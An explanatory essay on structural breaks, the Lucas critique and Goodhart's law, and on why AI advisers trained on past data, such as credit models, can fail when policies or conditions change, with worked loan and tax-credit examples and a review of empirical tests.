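# Structural breaks, the Lucas critique and AI advice based on past data

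## Base rates and three reasons they stop applying

An AI adviser is any trained system whose output people use to make decisions, from a bank's credit model to a chat assistant. It judges a new case by how often things happened in past cases and what tended to lead to what. Such patterns sometimes stop holding, and econometricians, who apply statistics to economic data, have long studied why. One cause is a structural break, a lasting change in the process that produces the data. Another is a change in policy. The economist Robert Lucas argued, in what is now called the Lucas critique, that people change their behaviour when a policy changes, so patterns from the old policy may not hold under the new one. An AI adviser faces both problems because its training data, however plentiful, all come from the past.

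The simplest thing an adviser can learn is a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurs in a defined group of cases. Somebody has to choose the group, because the same borrower can be counted among all borrowers, borrowers in one city or borrowers in their first job, and the default rate may differ in each. Relying on a group's base rate means assuming that the process that produced the past cases will also produce the next one.

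Banking rules build in this assumption. The Basel Committee (2022), the body of supervisors that writes international banking standards, requires banks that use their own risk models to sort companies, governments and other banks into grades, and to set each grade's probability of default at a long-run average of past yearly default rates. Banks must also review their estimates at least once a year and allow for changes in lending practice, evidently because averages can become outdated, but the long-run average remains the required starting point.

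Most advisers also use relationships, patterns that connect something known about a case, such as a borrower's income, with the outcome. A chat assistant does this less visibly than a credit model. It isn't given a table of default rates, but when a user asks how risky it is to lend money to a friend's new restaurant, its answer draws on how such ventures fared in text from before its training cutoff, the latest date represented in its training data.

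### Regimes and structural breaks

A regime is a period in which the process that produces the data stays the same. A structural break ends one regime and starts another, so a record that spans three regimes contains two breaks. *SVARs with breaks* (2024), a paper on models of several economic series at once, uses this equivalence to set up its analysis. Only a change in the process counts as a break. If a lender who usually sees five defaults a month sees ten, and then five again, the increase may have been bad luck.

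*Structural Breaks* (Hansen, 2012), a lecture on forecasting, sorts breaks by whether they change the average level of a variable, its variance (how widely the values scatter around the average), or the relationship between variables. A break in the average level is a location shift. A break in variance may leave the best single guess unchanged, as Hansen notes, while making the stated margin of error wrong.

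*Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) distinguishes rare, large changes, such as a policy reform or a new currency, from relationships that shift slightly all the time and from economies that alternate between a few states, such as recession and expansion. It argues that choosing among these descriptions is first an economic judgement and then a statistical one. That seems right. A recession eventually ends, but for a lender it is a break if it outlasts the decisions the lender has to make during it, as it easily can.

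### A lender with 2,000 past loans

Suppose a lender's adviser has learned from 2,000 past loans, of which 100, or 5%, defaulted. The lender sees about 100 new loan outcomes each month. Lending is profitable only while fewer than 7% of borrowers default, so the adviser recommends it.

Then the true rate rises to 10%. The learned figure of 5% is now stale, meaning it was accurate for the period the data came from but no longer is. The lender can expect about ten defaults a month instead of five, and loses money for as long as it follows the advice. It never observes the true rate, only the monthly count, and at least three quite different explanations would fit that count.

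The simplest reason a base rate stops applying is that the world has changed. In a recession, for example, some borrowers lose their jobs, and people who would have repaid their loans in a normal year cannot.

A base rate can also stop applying because people have responded to a new policy rule. A policy rule is how an authority or firm regularly sets taxes, interest rates, prices or eligibility, as the people affected understand it. Suppose the government announces a debt-relief scheme for borrowers who have fallen behind. Falling behind now has milder consequences, so some borrowers who could pay stop paying. Something like this happened after Countrywide Financial, an American mortgage lender, settled lawsuits by state governments by promising easier terms to seriously delinquent borrowers. *Mortgage Modification and Strategic Behavior* (Mayer, Morrison and colleagues, 2014) found that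 Countrywide's monthly delinquency rate rose by more than 0.54 percentage points immediately after the announcement, a relative increase of about a tenth.

Borrowers can respond to a relief scheme before it exists. Koustas, Weber and Yannelis (2026), in *Beliefs and Actions under Government Policy Uncertainty*, surveyed Americans with student loans about what they expected the government to do, and linked the answers to credit records. Borrowers who were optimistic about future payment pauses paid $40 a month less, and were 7.5 percentage points more likely to be delinquent once payments resumed. This study and the Countrywide study both show that relief, whether available or expected, can increase missed payments, but neither shows a relief scheme doubling a default rate. The Countrywide effect is much smaller than the jump in the loan example, and the student-loan figure compares optimists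 with other borrowers rather than measuring a change in the overall rate.

The remaining explanation is that the adviser's own predictions raised the rate. This is called performative prediction, where a prediction changes the outcome it predicts because people act on it. Suppose the adviser rates certain applicants as risky and the lender charges them more interest. The higher payments then push some of them into default. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives this loop as a prime example. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) describes a second way predictions can change outcomes. Applicants react to the model by changing what it measures, such as their payment patterns, so the correlations in the old data stop holding. Applicants who have learned to look safe then get loans that the lender would once have refused them.

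These explanations look alike in the monthly count. Machine-learning researchers use the term concept drift for a change over time in the process that produces a model's data. In *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026) argue that drifts with different causes can be indistinguishable in the data and still call for different responses. Different causes did leave different traces in their simulations, where they controlled every variable, so a lender who records more than defaults might be able to tell them apart. The adviser's own influence may also act alongside other causes. In *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024) point out that an ordinary drift detector cannot distinguish drift caused by the model's predictions from drift caused by something else.

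Real lenders' data can leave the question permanently unanswered. Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, compared loans from LendingClub, an American online lender, and found a default rate of 15.6% for loans made in 2013 and 23.3% for those made in 2016. They could not establish why. The public dataset leaves out loans that were still running when its time window closed, and it does not give the length of each loan, so part of the rise might reflect which of the later loans had already ended in repayment or default. A lender who sees defaults double should check for this first, since the change may be in the records rather than the borrowers.

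The cause matters because the remedies differ:

- **A recession.** Retraining on new loans may be enough, since recent outcomes describe the conditions that the next borrowers will face, at least until the recession ends.
- **A debt-relief scheme.** Retraining can pick up the effect of a scheme already in force, but no amount of past data records how borrowers respond to a rule that nobody has tried, which is the core of Lucas's argument.
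- **The adviser's own predictions.** Retraining can end up chasing the adviser's own influence, because each new model changes behaviour again and, as Kehrenberg and colleagues observe, soon needs retraining in its turn.

### Stale facts, stale rates and stale relationships

A single outdated fact is easier to correct than an outdated base rate. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of large general-purpose models, gives the example of a model with training data from before 2023 that has to name Lionel Messi's football team. It may favour Paris Saint-Germain, which he has left for Inter Miami, but one up-to-date source is enough to correct the error. In the loan example, the lender can likewise learn from one news report whether a debt-relief scheme exists. But the proportion of borrowers who will stop paying because of the scheme is a base rate, and the lender can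 measure it only by waiting for a good number of cases.

A relationship is harder still. Suppose the adviser also knows whether each borrower has a secure job. In the past data nine borrowers in ten did, and 4% of them defaulted, against 14% of the others, which makes 5% overall. The overall rate can reach 10% in several ways:

| Situation | Share with secure jobs | Default rate, secure jobs | Default rate, insecure jobs | Overall default rate |
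|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past data | 90% | 4% | 14% | 5% |
| More applicants with insecure jobs | 40% | 4% | 14% | 10% |
| Everyone twice as likely to default | 90% | 8% | 28% | 10% |
| Job security no longer makes a difference | 90% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

If more applicants have insecure jobs, only the overall rate is out of date. The figures for each group still hold, and lending to people with secure jobs still pays. If everyone's risk has doubled, the adviser still ranks borrowers correctly, but its risk estimates are too low, and at 8% even lending to the safer group now loses money. In the bottom row, the ranking is also worthless, so a lender who responds by accepting only people with secure jobs gains nothing.

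The LendingClub loans look most like the case in which everyone's risk goes up. Shoeibi and colleagues trained models on loans from 2013 and applied them to loans from 2016. The best model gave a random defaulter a higher risk than a random repayer about 65% of the time in 2013 and 66% in 2016, compared with 50% for guessing. The ranking was never strong, but it did not get worse. The predicted probabilities were too low, and a single upward adjustment to all of them removed between 64% and 93% of the error in their level. Models trained on 2016 loans ranked borrowers only slightly better than the 2013 models did.

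Given this pattern, a lender would first try recalibration, which corrects the level of the predictions but leaves the ranking unchanged, and would retrain only if that failed. However, the researchers calculated their adjustment from the 2016 outcomes, which a lender does not have at the time of lending. They also tested their checks by adding artificial changes to the relationship. The checks responded clearly only to the largest change, and only for one type of model, so they may have missed smaller changes in the real data.

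American mortgage default rates fell around the 2008 financial crisis even though borrowers with the same recorded characteristics became somewhat riskier. Lesnik and Schäfer (2025), in *Probabilistic Rule Models as Diagnostic Layers*, compared loans from 2006 and 2010 in the records of Fannie Mae, a company that buys mortgages from lenders. The overall default rate fell from 2.88% to 0.58%, mainly, they argue, because banks had become much stricter about whom they accepted. Among borrowers with credit scores below 706, it fell from 6.36% to 2.77%. But a model trained on the 2006 loans, which took the better qualities of the 2010 borrowers into account, predicted that only 2.4% of this group would default. The gap is modest, and changes in things the model did not record could explain some of it.

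The lender can just as easily mistake a change in the base rate for a change in a relationship. Accuracy and similar scores depend on how common the outcome is. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) explains that an alarm based on a model's error rate can therefore go off when only the base rate has changed. To find out whether a relationship has changed, the lender has to follow each group separately, which leaves much less data for each one. If a tenth of borrowers have insecure jobs, only about ten of the hundred outcomes that arrive each month concern them.

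Knowing which base rate is out of date does not explain why. A recession can push more people into insecure work, or it can raise everyone's risk. A debt-relief scheme can change which borrowers default, which is a harder problem for an adviser that ranks borrowers by past behaviour. Mayer and colleagues estimated that Countrywide's scheme increased defaults most among the borrowers who were otherwise least likely to default. A model trained on earlier loans would have marked these borrowers as safe.

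## How a new policy changes the behaviour that past data recorded

Some Countrywide borrowers who could pay stopped paying because the lender had changed its terms for people who fell behind. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas argued that such responses undermine policy advice drawn from past data in general. He was writing about the large statistical models that governments used to choose taxes and spending. He concluded that simulations with these models could in principle give no useful information about what a different policy would do. He also thought the models forecast well, and much of the paper explains how both could be true.

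### The assumption that behaviour stays fixed

The models had this general form:

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, e(t))

Here y(t) is the state of the economy in period t, such as the levels of consumption and investment. The term x(t) covers outside influences, including policy choices such as tax rates, and e(t) is a random shock. The term θ (theta) is a list of fixed numbers that describe behaviour, such as how much of an extra dollar of income people spend. Economists estimated θ from past data, fed different future paths for x into the model, and compared the results. The comparison makes sense only if θ stays the same whichever path the government chooses.

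Lucas argued that θ, the set of parameters economists estimate from past data, would not stay the same when policy changes. These parameters summarise people's decisions, most of which depend on what they expect. A firm can't decide whether to buy a machine without some view of future prices and taxes, so that view is built into the estimated θ. An economist who uses the old θ to predict the effects of a new policy is assuming that people will still expect the old one.

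Lucas was concerned with the gap between the true θ before the policy change and the true θ after it. This gap is separate from any error in estimating θ, and more data from before the change do not reduce it.

Lucas proposed describing policy as a rule with its own parameters, λ (lambda), and writing θ, the parameters that describe people's behaviour, as a function of them, θ(λ). Suppose a central bank raises interest rates by half a point for every extra point of inflation, then decides to raise them by one and a half points instead. The old method, which holds θ fixed, can account for the new path of interest rates. But firms will also come to expect a tougher response to inflation and may set their prices differently, which the old method leaves out.

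Economists call a number like θ a structural parameter if it stays the same when the policy rule changes. A reduced-form relationship is a statistical pattern between observed variables, estimated without modelling why people act as they do. Lucas objected that economists had treated reduced-form relationships as if they were structural.

Lucas's simplest example is about consumption. People base their spending on the income they expect in the long run, and because income fluctuates, they treat a rise as partly temporary and adjust their spending slowly. An equation fitted to their past behaviour will show this slow adjustment. If the government announces a permanent supplement to everyone's income, people who believe the announcement adjust at once, but the equation wrongly predicts that they will take years. The error eventually fades if the supplement is constant, but Lucas showed that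 it never fades if the supplement grows steadily.

### A tax credit worth seven times as much

An investment tax credit lets firms deduct part of the price of new equipment from their tax bill. The economists Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated how such credits, including an American one from 1962, affect investment, and Lucas regarded their work as the best of its kind. Hall and Jorgenson treated every tax change as permanent. But a government fighting a recession wants firms to see the credit as temporary, so that they buy equipment sooner.

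To test how much this belief matters, Lucas imagined a credit that switches on and off at random. If the credit is off this year, it will be on next year with probability q, and if it is on, it will stay on with probability p. Firms know both probabilities. He set the cost of capital, r, the return a firm must earn on the money it ties up in equipment, at 14% a year. He set depreciation, δ (delta), the share of a machine that wears out each year, at 15%.

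A $100 machine and a 10% credit illustrate the result. With no credit now or later, a firm pays $100, gives up $14 it could have earned elsewhere, and after a year has 85% of a machine, worth $85, so the year's use costs it $29.

If the credit is in effect and everyone believes it is permanent, the firm pays $90 for the machine, or $102.60 including the cost of capital. A new machine will also cost $90 next year, so the remaining 85% of the firm's machine will be worth only $76.50. A year's use therefore costs $26.10, just $2.90 less than it would without the credit.

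If the credit will certainly end after this year, the firm still pays $90 now, but next year new machines will cost $100 again and its year-old machine will be worth $85. A year's use then costs only $17.60, so this is a very good year to buy. If a credit is due next year instead, a firm that buys now pays the full $100, and its machine will lose value as soon as the credit arrives. A year's use then costs $37.50, so the firm does better to wait.

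In Lucas's model the amount of equipment that firms want rises in proportion as this yearly cost falls. The effect of switching the credit on is therefore proportional to

1 + r + (q − p)(1 − δ)

The term 1 + r is the saving on the purchase, including the cost of capital. A higher p reduces the effect, because a credit that continues also lowers the value of the machine the firm already owns. A higher q increases the effect, because firms have been delaying purchases in the hope of a credit.

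| What firms expect | q | p | Yearly cost, credit off | Yearly cost, credit on | Saving | Effect compared with a permanent credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No credit is likely, but once on it stays | 0 | 1 | $29.00 | $26.10 | $2.90 | 1 |
| Off for five years on average, then on for one | 0.2 | 0 | $30.70 | $17.60 | $13.10 | 4.5 |
| On and off in alternate years | 1 | 0 | $37.50 | $17.60 | $19.90 | 6.9 |

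An economist who assumed the credit was permanent would underestimate the effect of a credit that is always temporary by a factor of about seven. In the more realistic case, with the credit off for five years and on for one, the factor is about 4.5. Lucas expected the factor to be somewhat smaller in reality because his calculation lets firms adjust fully within a year, but he still thought the true effect could be several times the Hall and Jorgenson estimate. He accepted that Hall and Jorgenson's method gives the right answer for a credit that firms believe is permanent.

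The figures compare years with and without the credit under a rule that firms already know, so they don't measure the effect of introducing such a rule. In the alternating case, a year's use of a machine costs $37.50 when the credit is off, against $29 in a country that never offers one, so firms want less equipment in those years than they would without the policy. Someone who looked only at the jump in investment when the credit came on would miss this reduction.

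That jump is a reduced-form relationship, and it differs in every row of the table. In this model the cost of capital, the depreciation rate and the strength of demand are structural. Anyone who knows them can work out the jump for values of p and q that no government has tried, but it is hard to know which values firms assume. Lucas doubted that anyone could find those values for the 1962 credit, because firms had no earlier pattern to judge it by.

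### A trade-off that disappears when a government uses it

Until the end of the 1960s, American data showed a fairly steady pattern called the Phillips curve, in which unemployment was low when inflation was high. Many economists concluded that a government could permanently reduce unemployment by accepting permanently higher inflation. Lucas described an economy in which the data would show a similar pattern, with high output when inflation was high, even though no government could exploit it.

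In this economy, suppliers sell in many separate markets, and each one immediately sees the price in its own market but not the general level of prices. If a supplier's price is higher than expected, demand in its market may have risen, which would make it profitable to produce more, or all prices may have risen together, which would leave the supplier no better off. The supplier can't tell which, so it assumes a bit of both and produces somewhat more. When inflation is unexpectedly high, suppliers everywhere make this mistake at once and total output rises.

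In symbols, with s for how strongly suppliers react:

output above trend = s × (actual inflation − expected inflation)

Suppose s is 0.5 and suppliers have learned to expect inflation of 2%. Output is then 1% above trend in a year when inflation is 4%, and 1% below trend in a year when it is zero. After some decades of this, a statistician will find that each extra point of inflation reliably goes with an extra half point of output. Now the government decides to keep inflation at 4% permanently. Once suppliers expect 4%, the difference in the brackets is zero, so output returns to trend while inflation stays higher than before.

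The value of s can change too. Lucas derived it from the share of unpredictable price movement that comes from individual markets rather than the general price level. If the two sources have equal variance, suppliers attribute half of a price surprise to their own market. If an erratic government triples the variance of the general price level, they attribute only a quarter, and s falls by half. A government that frequently uses surprise inflation to raise output therefore gets less extra output from each surprise.

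Economists had tested whether the trade-off was permanent by including past inflation in their equations and adding up the coefficients. Lucas showed that this test can indicate a permanent trade-off even in a model economy that has none, if high inflation in one year tends to carry over partly into the next.

The argument gained attention in the 1970s, when the United States had high inflation and high unemployment together, a combination the old Phillips curve did not predict. Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues (2015) note in *Criticizing the Lucas Critique*, a history of how economists responded to Lucas, that American inflation reached 12% in December 1974 and unemployment reached 9% a month later. The builders of the criticised models disputed whether changed expectations were the main reason.

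### Why good forecasts are weak evidence for policy advice

If θ never changed, a good forecasting record would be a reason to trust a model's policy simulations too, since both would depend on having θ about right. Lucas observed that forecasters didn't act as if θ were fixed. They made little use of data from before 1947, and they re-estimated their equations often. When an equation's predictions had been too high for a while, they lowered its intercept (the constant term) by the average of the recent errors. These adjustments were one reason the published forecasts from the Wharton model, a leading American model of the time, were better than its published equations would have produced.

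Such adjustments work because most of last quarter's changes persist into the next. Suppose the lender's default rate rises from 5% to 10% after the government introduces a debt-relief scheme. If the adviser adds its average recent error to each new forecast, after some months it will correctly predict about 10%. But when the lender asks what would happen if the government made the scheme twice as generous, the adviser has only a correction of five percentage points, which doesn't show how borrowers would respond to more generous terms.

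Lucas used a model in which θ, the parameters that describe behaviour, takes a small random step each period. The uncertainty about θ is small one period ahead, so a forecaster who keeps updating does well. After 100 periods the variance is 100 times as large, and it keeps growing without limit, so a long simulation is worthless. When people respond to policy, the direction of the steps depends on the policy that the simulation is used to evaluate, so the steps are no longer random.

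Lucas thought that some policies change people's behaviour too quickly for even an up-to-date model to be reliable over the next few quarters. If a government announces a temporary income tax surcharge, for example, people who know it will end have little reason to cut their spending. The share of their after-tax income that they spend therefore jumps at once, and the model's short-term forecast fails along with its long-term one.

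The Lucas critique was not an attack on forecasting. In *Macroeconomics after Lucas*, Sargent (2025) recalls that one of Lucas's rules for his own research was to preserve the quantitative successes of earlier economists, including those who built the Keynesian models.

Lucas and Sargent generalised the argument in *After Keynesian Macroeconomics* (1978). A reduced-form model is enough to predict what comes next if nobody changes the rules. To compare policies, an economist has to know which structural parameters stay the same and how the others change. The data alone can't settle this, because infinitely many sets of structural parameters fit the same reduced form. For example, a rise in missed payments after a relief announcement could mean that borrowers want the relief, or that they took the announcement as a sign that the lender was in trouble and unlikely to chase its debts. Both explanations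 fit the record equally well, but they lead to different predictions about a second scheme announced by a healthy lender.

Lucas and Sargent also applied this to informal advice. An economist who recommends a policy without writing down any equations still relies on assumptions about what will stay the same, but nobody else can inspect them. A chat assistant that recommends a new pricing policy in a few fluent paragraphs relies on hidden assumptions in much the same way.

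### When people's responses are predictable

The remedy in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* works only if people understand a new rule in the same way as the economist predicting their response. If a government announces and explains a tax credit that takes effect in every recession, firms can form a sensible view of how likely the credit is to be in force, and an economist can use the same view to calculate their response. When a government instead makes a series of unexplained decisions, people discover the pattern gradually or not at all, and Lucas thought no model could predict the result. He concluded that policymakers who want to forecast how citizens will respond "must take the latter into their confidence."

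Lucas usually calculated people's responses by assuming rational expectations, meaning that the probabilities people assign to events match the true ones. Critics have often attacked this assumption, but Goutsmedt and colleagues argue that the Lucas critique doesn't depend on it, and they seem to be right. θ will move as long as people's expectations change in some way when policy changes. Assuming rational expectations is one way to calculate how far it moves, and an economist who rejects that assumption needs another way.

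A more serious limitation is that the argument shows that θ can change but not by how much. In the tax credit example, it changes by a factor of seven, because the timing of purchases depends almost entirely on what firms expect. Lucas remarked that for many questions about taxation the same point would be a technicality. He also accepted that θ sometimes drifts for reasons unrelated to policy, such as new technology.

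### Earlier versions of the argument

Lucas wrote that earlier economists had at least implied almost everything in his essay. He credited Frank Knight, whose *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* appeared in 1921, with the idea that forecasters and the people they study must share a view of the future. In 1938 the Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch had criticised an early statistical model of the business cycle on similar grounds. As Goutsmedt and colleagues recount, Frisch distinguished "autonomous" relationships, which survive when other parts of the economy change, from those that exist only because several other relationships happen to hold at the same time.

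In 1944, the Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo used the example of a car to explain autonomy, the degree to which a relationship keeps holding when other things change. Someone who tests a car on a flat, dry road can find a very accurate relationship between the position of the accelerator pedal and the top speed. That relationship is good enough for driving on that road, but it doesn't explain how the engine works, and it can fail as soon as any part of the car changes. The laws of friction and heat are more autonomous because they still hold when a part breaks. Haavelmo also distinguished autonomy from persistence, since a pattern may hold for decades only because nothing has happened that would break it. An adviser's long record of accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a pattern will survive a new rule, unless the rules also changed during that record.

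Jacob Marschak, who came closest to the problem of giving advice, wrote in 1953 that a government predicting the effects of its decisions must allow for changes in the structure of the economy, including changes caused by those decisions. But according to Goutsmedt and colleagues, he expected few policies to have this effect, and he thought economists could work out the new structure from new data and their knowledge of past changes. Lucas added the claim that the model's parameters, θ, change systematically whenever the policy rule does, so economists should expect the problem in ordinary policy work.

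### Goodhart's law

People often mention the Lucas critique together with Goodhart's law. The British economist Charles Goodhart remarked at a conference in Sydney that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes." In the early 1970s central banks had begun to set targets for the amount of money in the economy to control inflation. Goodhart's own early work with Andrew Crockett had found quite a stable relationship between money and the rest of the British economy, according to *Changing Fortunes of Central Banking* (2018). In *Goodhart's law* (2018), he describes how each country chose to target the measure of money that had tracked national income most reliably. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown was generally worst for the measure that the country had targeted.

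He meant this as a joke with some truth in it, and he points out that he had no deeper analysis like Lucas's. His law is broader in that it also covers officials who change their own behaviour, or overlook other people's manipulation, so that they can report meeting a target. But it is narrower in that it applies only when somebody uses a regularity as a means of control. In Lucas's tax credit example, the old pattern fails even though nobody is targeting a statistic. The law also gives no way to predict the new pattern. Later writers have stretched it so far that Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, say it is perhaps no longer clear what the term means.

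*Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) supplies some of the missing analysis by studying a scoring model trained on honest data and then applied to people who know how it works. Suppose a score rises by two points for each unit of some measure, and each additional bit of faking costs more than the last, so people stop after faking half a unit. Everyone's score is then one point too high, and the statistician can correct this by subtracting one point from each. Hennessy and Goodhart show that this kind of correction restores the original model's accuracy when costs depend on the amount of faking. The correction follows Lucas's recipe, with the cost of faking as the structural parameter, but the statistician must know that cost, which a real lender would have to estimate.

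### Two questions for an adviser

An adviser may use the same data to give the same number in answer to "What will happen?" and "What will happen if we change the rule?", but that number may be right only for the first question. Suppose a shop offers a discount in four weeks of each year, and sales rise by 30% in those weeks. If the owner asks how much stock to order for the next discount week, 30% extra is a sensible answer. It probably isn't a sensible estimate of the effect of offering the same discount every week, because many of the extra sales came from customers who stocked up when they expected prices to rise again, just as firms buy machines while a tax credit lasts.

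The owner is taking an action in both cases, but past data are a fair guide to an extra discount week that customers see as part of the usual pattern. They are a less reliable guide to a permanent discount, because it changes what customers expect. The same distinction applies when a bank moves from granting payment holidays to a few borrowers, case by case, to promising one to everybody who falls two months behind.

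To answer the second question, an adviser needs information that the shop's own sales records don't contain. It could look for similar shops that already have permanently low prices, or try to find out how many customers buy more in total and how many just buy at different times. The owner could also test the discount in one branch, but the test is useful only if customers there believe the low prices will last. If they think the discount will end after a month, they will stock up, and the owner will again measure the effect of a temporary discount.

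## Evidence on how much the Lucas critique matters

Lucas showed that people's behaviour can change with the policy rule, but how much it usually changes is an empirical question. Nearly two decades later, Ericsson and Irons reviewed every article in the Social Science Citation Index that cited his paper in *The Lucas Critique in Practice* (1995). They found virtually no empirical support for the critique, and numerous studies that seemed to refute it for particular relationships.

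Economists still disagree about whether the effect that the Lucas critique describes is usually small or the tests are too weak to detect it. If the effect is small, an adviser can often use patterns from an old policy to predict the results of a new one, but passing a weak test is not enough to justify relying on those patterns.

### The super exogeneity test

Ericsson and Irons relied on a test of super exogeneity, which they illustrated with the British demand for money. The test uses one equation for policy, such as how the central bank sets interest rates, and another for behaviour, such as how much money people hold at given incomes, prices and interest rates. The researcher first establishes that the policy equation changed at some date. If people's decisions depend on the policy they expect, the behavioural equation should change too. If it remains stable, economists call the policy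 variable super exogenous for the behavioural equation and conclude that the critique doesn't apply to that equation.

Hendry and Santos (2008) automated the procedure in *An Automatic Test of Super Exogeneity*. Their program finds the dates when the policy equation fits unusually badly, then checks whether the same dates matter in the behavioural equation. They concentrated on location shifts, which are changes in the average, because other changes are hard to detect in either equation. This makes the test less useful for this dispute, since a central bank can start to respond much more strongly to inflation without changing the average interest rate.

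### Simple models that seemed stable

The usual test case is the US Federal Reserve, which began to fight inflation much harder after Paul Volcker became chairman in 1979. In *Are “Deep” Parameters Stable?*, Estrella and Fuhrer (1999) compared backward-looking and forward-looking models on data from 1966 to 1997. Backward-looking models predict inflation and output from their own recent values and past interest rates, the approach Lucas criticised. Forward-looking models include people's expectations explicitly, as he recommended.

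Estrella and Fuhrer tested for breaks in 1979, 1982 and 1987, when the Federal Reserve changed its operating procedures or its chairman. They found no significant break in the backward-looking model at any of these dates, with p-values between 0.19 and 0.66. A p-value is the probability of seeing an apparent change at least this large if nothing really changed. They did find significant breaks in the forward-looking models at all three dates, with p-values below one in ten million for the simpler version.

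This result supports the old models less than it seems to. A model can include expectations and still describe them badly, and the simpler forward-looking model fitted so poorly that its inflation predictions tended to fall when actual inflation rose. When Estrella and Fuhrer searched for the most likely break date instead of choosing it in advance, the backward-looking model failed too, with a p-value of 0.019 and a break in the second quarter of 1983. Even for the 1979 change in the Federal Reserve's own behaviour, only one of their two tests found a break, and it did so narrowly.

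In *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, Rudebusch (2002) tried to explain how the policy rule could change while the simple models stayed stable. He built artificial economies in which people look ahead and understand the central bank's rule, so the critique holds by construction. Each economy ran for 30 years under one rule and then 30 years under another, both based on published estimates of the Federal Reserve's past behavior. In one pair, the bank raised interest rates by 1.1 points for each point of inflation under the first rule and by 2.1 points under the second. Rudebusch then fitted a backward-looking model to the artificial data and applied the Chow test, which checks whether an equation differs before and after a given date.

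He repeated this 5,000 times for each combination of economy and rules. A test of this kind gives a false alarm in 5% of cases when nothing has changed. The typical detection rate was 6% and the highest was 16%, even though there was a real change to detect every time. When he roughly doubled the effect of interest rates on spending, to a value he considered fairly extreme, the highest rate rose to 45%.

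Rudebusch concluded that the test found little because the coefficients of the fitted equations moved only slightly and the economy's simulated responses to shocks looked much the same under every rule. Some of his numbers leave room for doubt. In his very forward-looking economy, the coefficients on past inflation added up to 0.90 under one early rule and 0.73 under the later rule paired with it. On their own, these sums imply that a lasting push to inflation would eventually grow to ten times its initial size under the early rule and to less than four times under the later one. He also left out changes in averages, such as a lower inflation target, which are the easiest kind to detect. He warned that a model that survived past changes in policy may not suit a change unlike any of them.

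### Whether the tests could have found a change

Lindé (2001), in *Testing for the Lucas Critique*, had drawn a different conclusion from a similar experiment. He too simulated an economy in which the critique holds, and he confirmed that a change of policy substantially affected behaviour there. But the super exogeneity test failed to detect this effect in small samples of the artificial data. On this view, Ericsson and Irons found so little support for the critique because researchers had used a test that was very unlikely to provide it.

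Rudebusch objected that Lindé's type of model reproduces the ups and downs of real economies poorly, and that the simple consumption and money demand equations Lindé tested were no longer of much interest. Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, avoided both objections by using the same general type of model and the same type of backward-looking equations as Rudebusch. They also identified a specific reason for the missed breaks.

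A new policy rule can change the size of an equation's errors as well as its coefficients. In Lubik and Surico's simulated economy, the typical error of the inflation equation fell from 1.55 to 0.65 after the central bank became tougher. The standard Chow test assumes that errors are equally large in both periods, so it uses a single pooled figure, here about 1.25. That is nearly twice the true figure for the later period, so the test can miss a change in the coefficients that would be clear if measured against the later period's smaller errors. The remedy is to estimate the size of the errors separately for each period and weight the data accordingly.

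Lubik and Surico simulated 82 quarters under the old rule and 61 under the new one, to match the American data that economists usually compare, and repeated this 20,000 times. They set each test's threshold to give 5% false alarms. The table shows how often the tests found the break, with Rudebusch's results for comparison.

| Simulated change | Quarters before and after | Output equation, standard test | Output equation, corrected test | Inflation equation, standard test | Inflation equation, corrected test |
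|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rudebusch, rules based on US history | 120 and 120 | 6–16% | not used | 4–13% | not used |
| Lubik and Surico, weak to strong response to inflation | 82 and 61 | 3% | 17% | 9% | 45% |
| The same change with more data | 150 and 150 | 3% | 12% | 19% | 78% |
| Lubik and Surico, strong to stronger response | 82 and 61 | 6% | 16% | 10% | 23% |

The correction greatly improves the test for inflation, but the corrected test still misses most of the breaks in output. One possible reason, which Lubik and Surico acknowledge, is that the policy change had little effect on output in their model.

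The results also depend on how weak the old policy was. In Lubik and Surico's main case, the central bank at first raises interest rates by only 0.4 points for each point of inflation. Borrowing then becomes cheaper in real terms as inflation rises, and inflation expectations can partly fulfil themselves. Two of the early rules that Rudebusch took from the literature also had responses below one, but he raised them to 1.1 because his method needs a stable economy. He therefore excluded the shift from a response below one to one above it, which had the largest effect in Lubik and Surico's simulations. When they excluded it too, in the bottom row, the corrected test found the break in inflation only half as often.

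On actual US data from 1960 to 2005, the standard test found no break in output or inflation, but the corrected test found breaks in both. A further test dated the change in the interest rate equation to the third quarter of 1980, in inflation to the second quarter of 1981, and in output to the second quarter of 1983, the same quarter that Estrella and Fuhrer had identified. The change in policy therefore came before the changes in behaviour, as the critique predicts.

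The order of events doesn't prove that policy was the cause, because shocks to the economy may also have become smaller after the early 1980s. In Lubik and Surico's model, smaller shocks could explain why inflation and output became less volatile, but not why inflation began to fade faster after each rise. If the model is right, this favours policy as the explanation.

An adviser can use the detection rates to calculate how much a passed test lowers the chance of a break. Suppose the adviser initially thinks there is a 50% chance that an inflation equation has broken. In Lubik and Surico's main case, the standard test misses 91% of real breaks and correctly reports stability 95% of the time when there is no break. A pass on this test lowers the chance of a break only to 49%, while a pass on the corrected test lowers it to 37%. With 150 quarters on each side of the break, a pass on the corrected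 test lowers it to 19%, but that requires 75 years of data.

A lender with monthly loan outcomes collects observations faster, but it can make the same mistake. Before treating a passed test as reassurance, its adviser could add a break of the size the lender fears to artificial data and count how often the test detects it. If the test detects the break only one time in ten, a pass on the real data is almost no evidence that a break of that size is absent.

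### Changes that people may not notice

In all these simulations, people understand the new rule as soon as it takes effect. Leeper and Zha (2003), in *Modest policy interventions*, asked what happens if people have to infer the rule from the central bank's actions. Their model has two regimes, one with slow money supply growth and one with fast. People can't observe the current regime, so they update their beliefs about it each month as new figures arrive.

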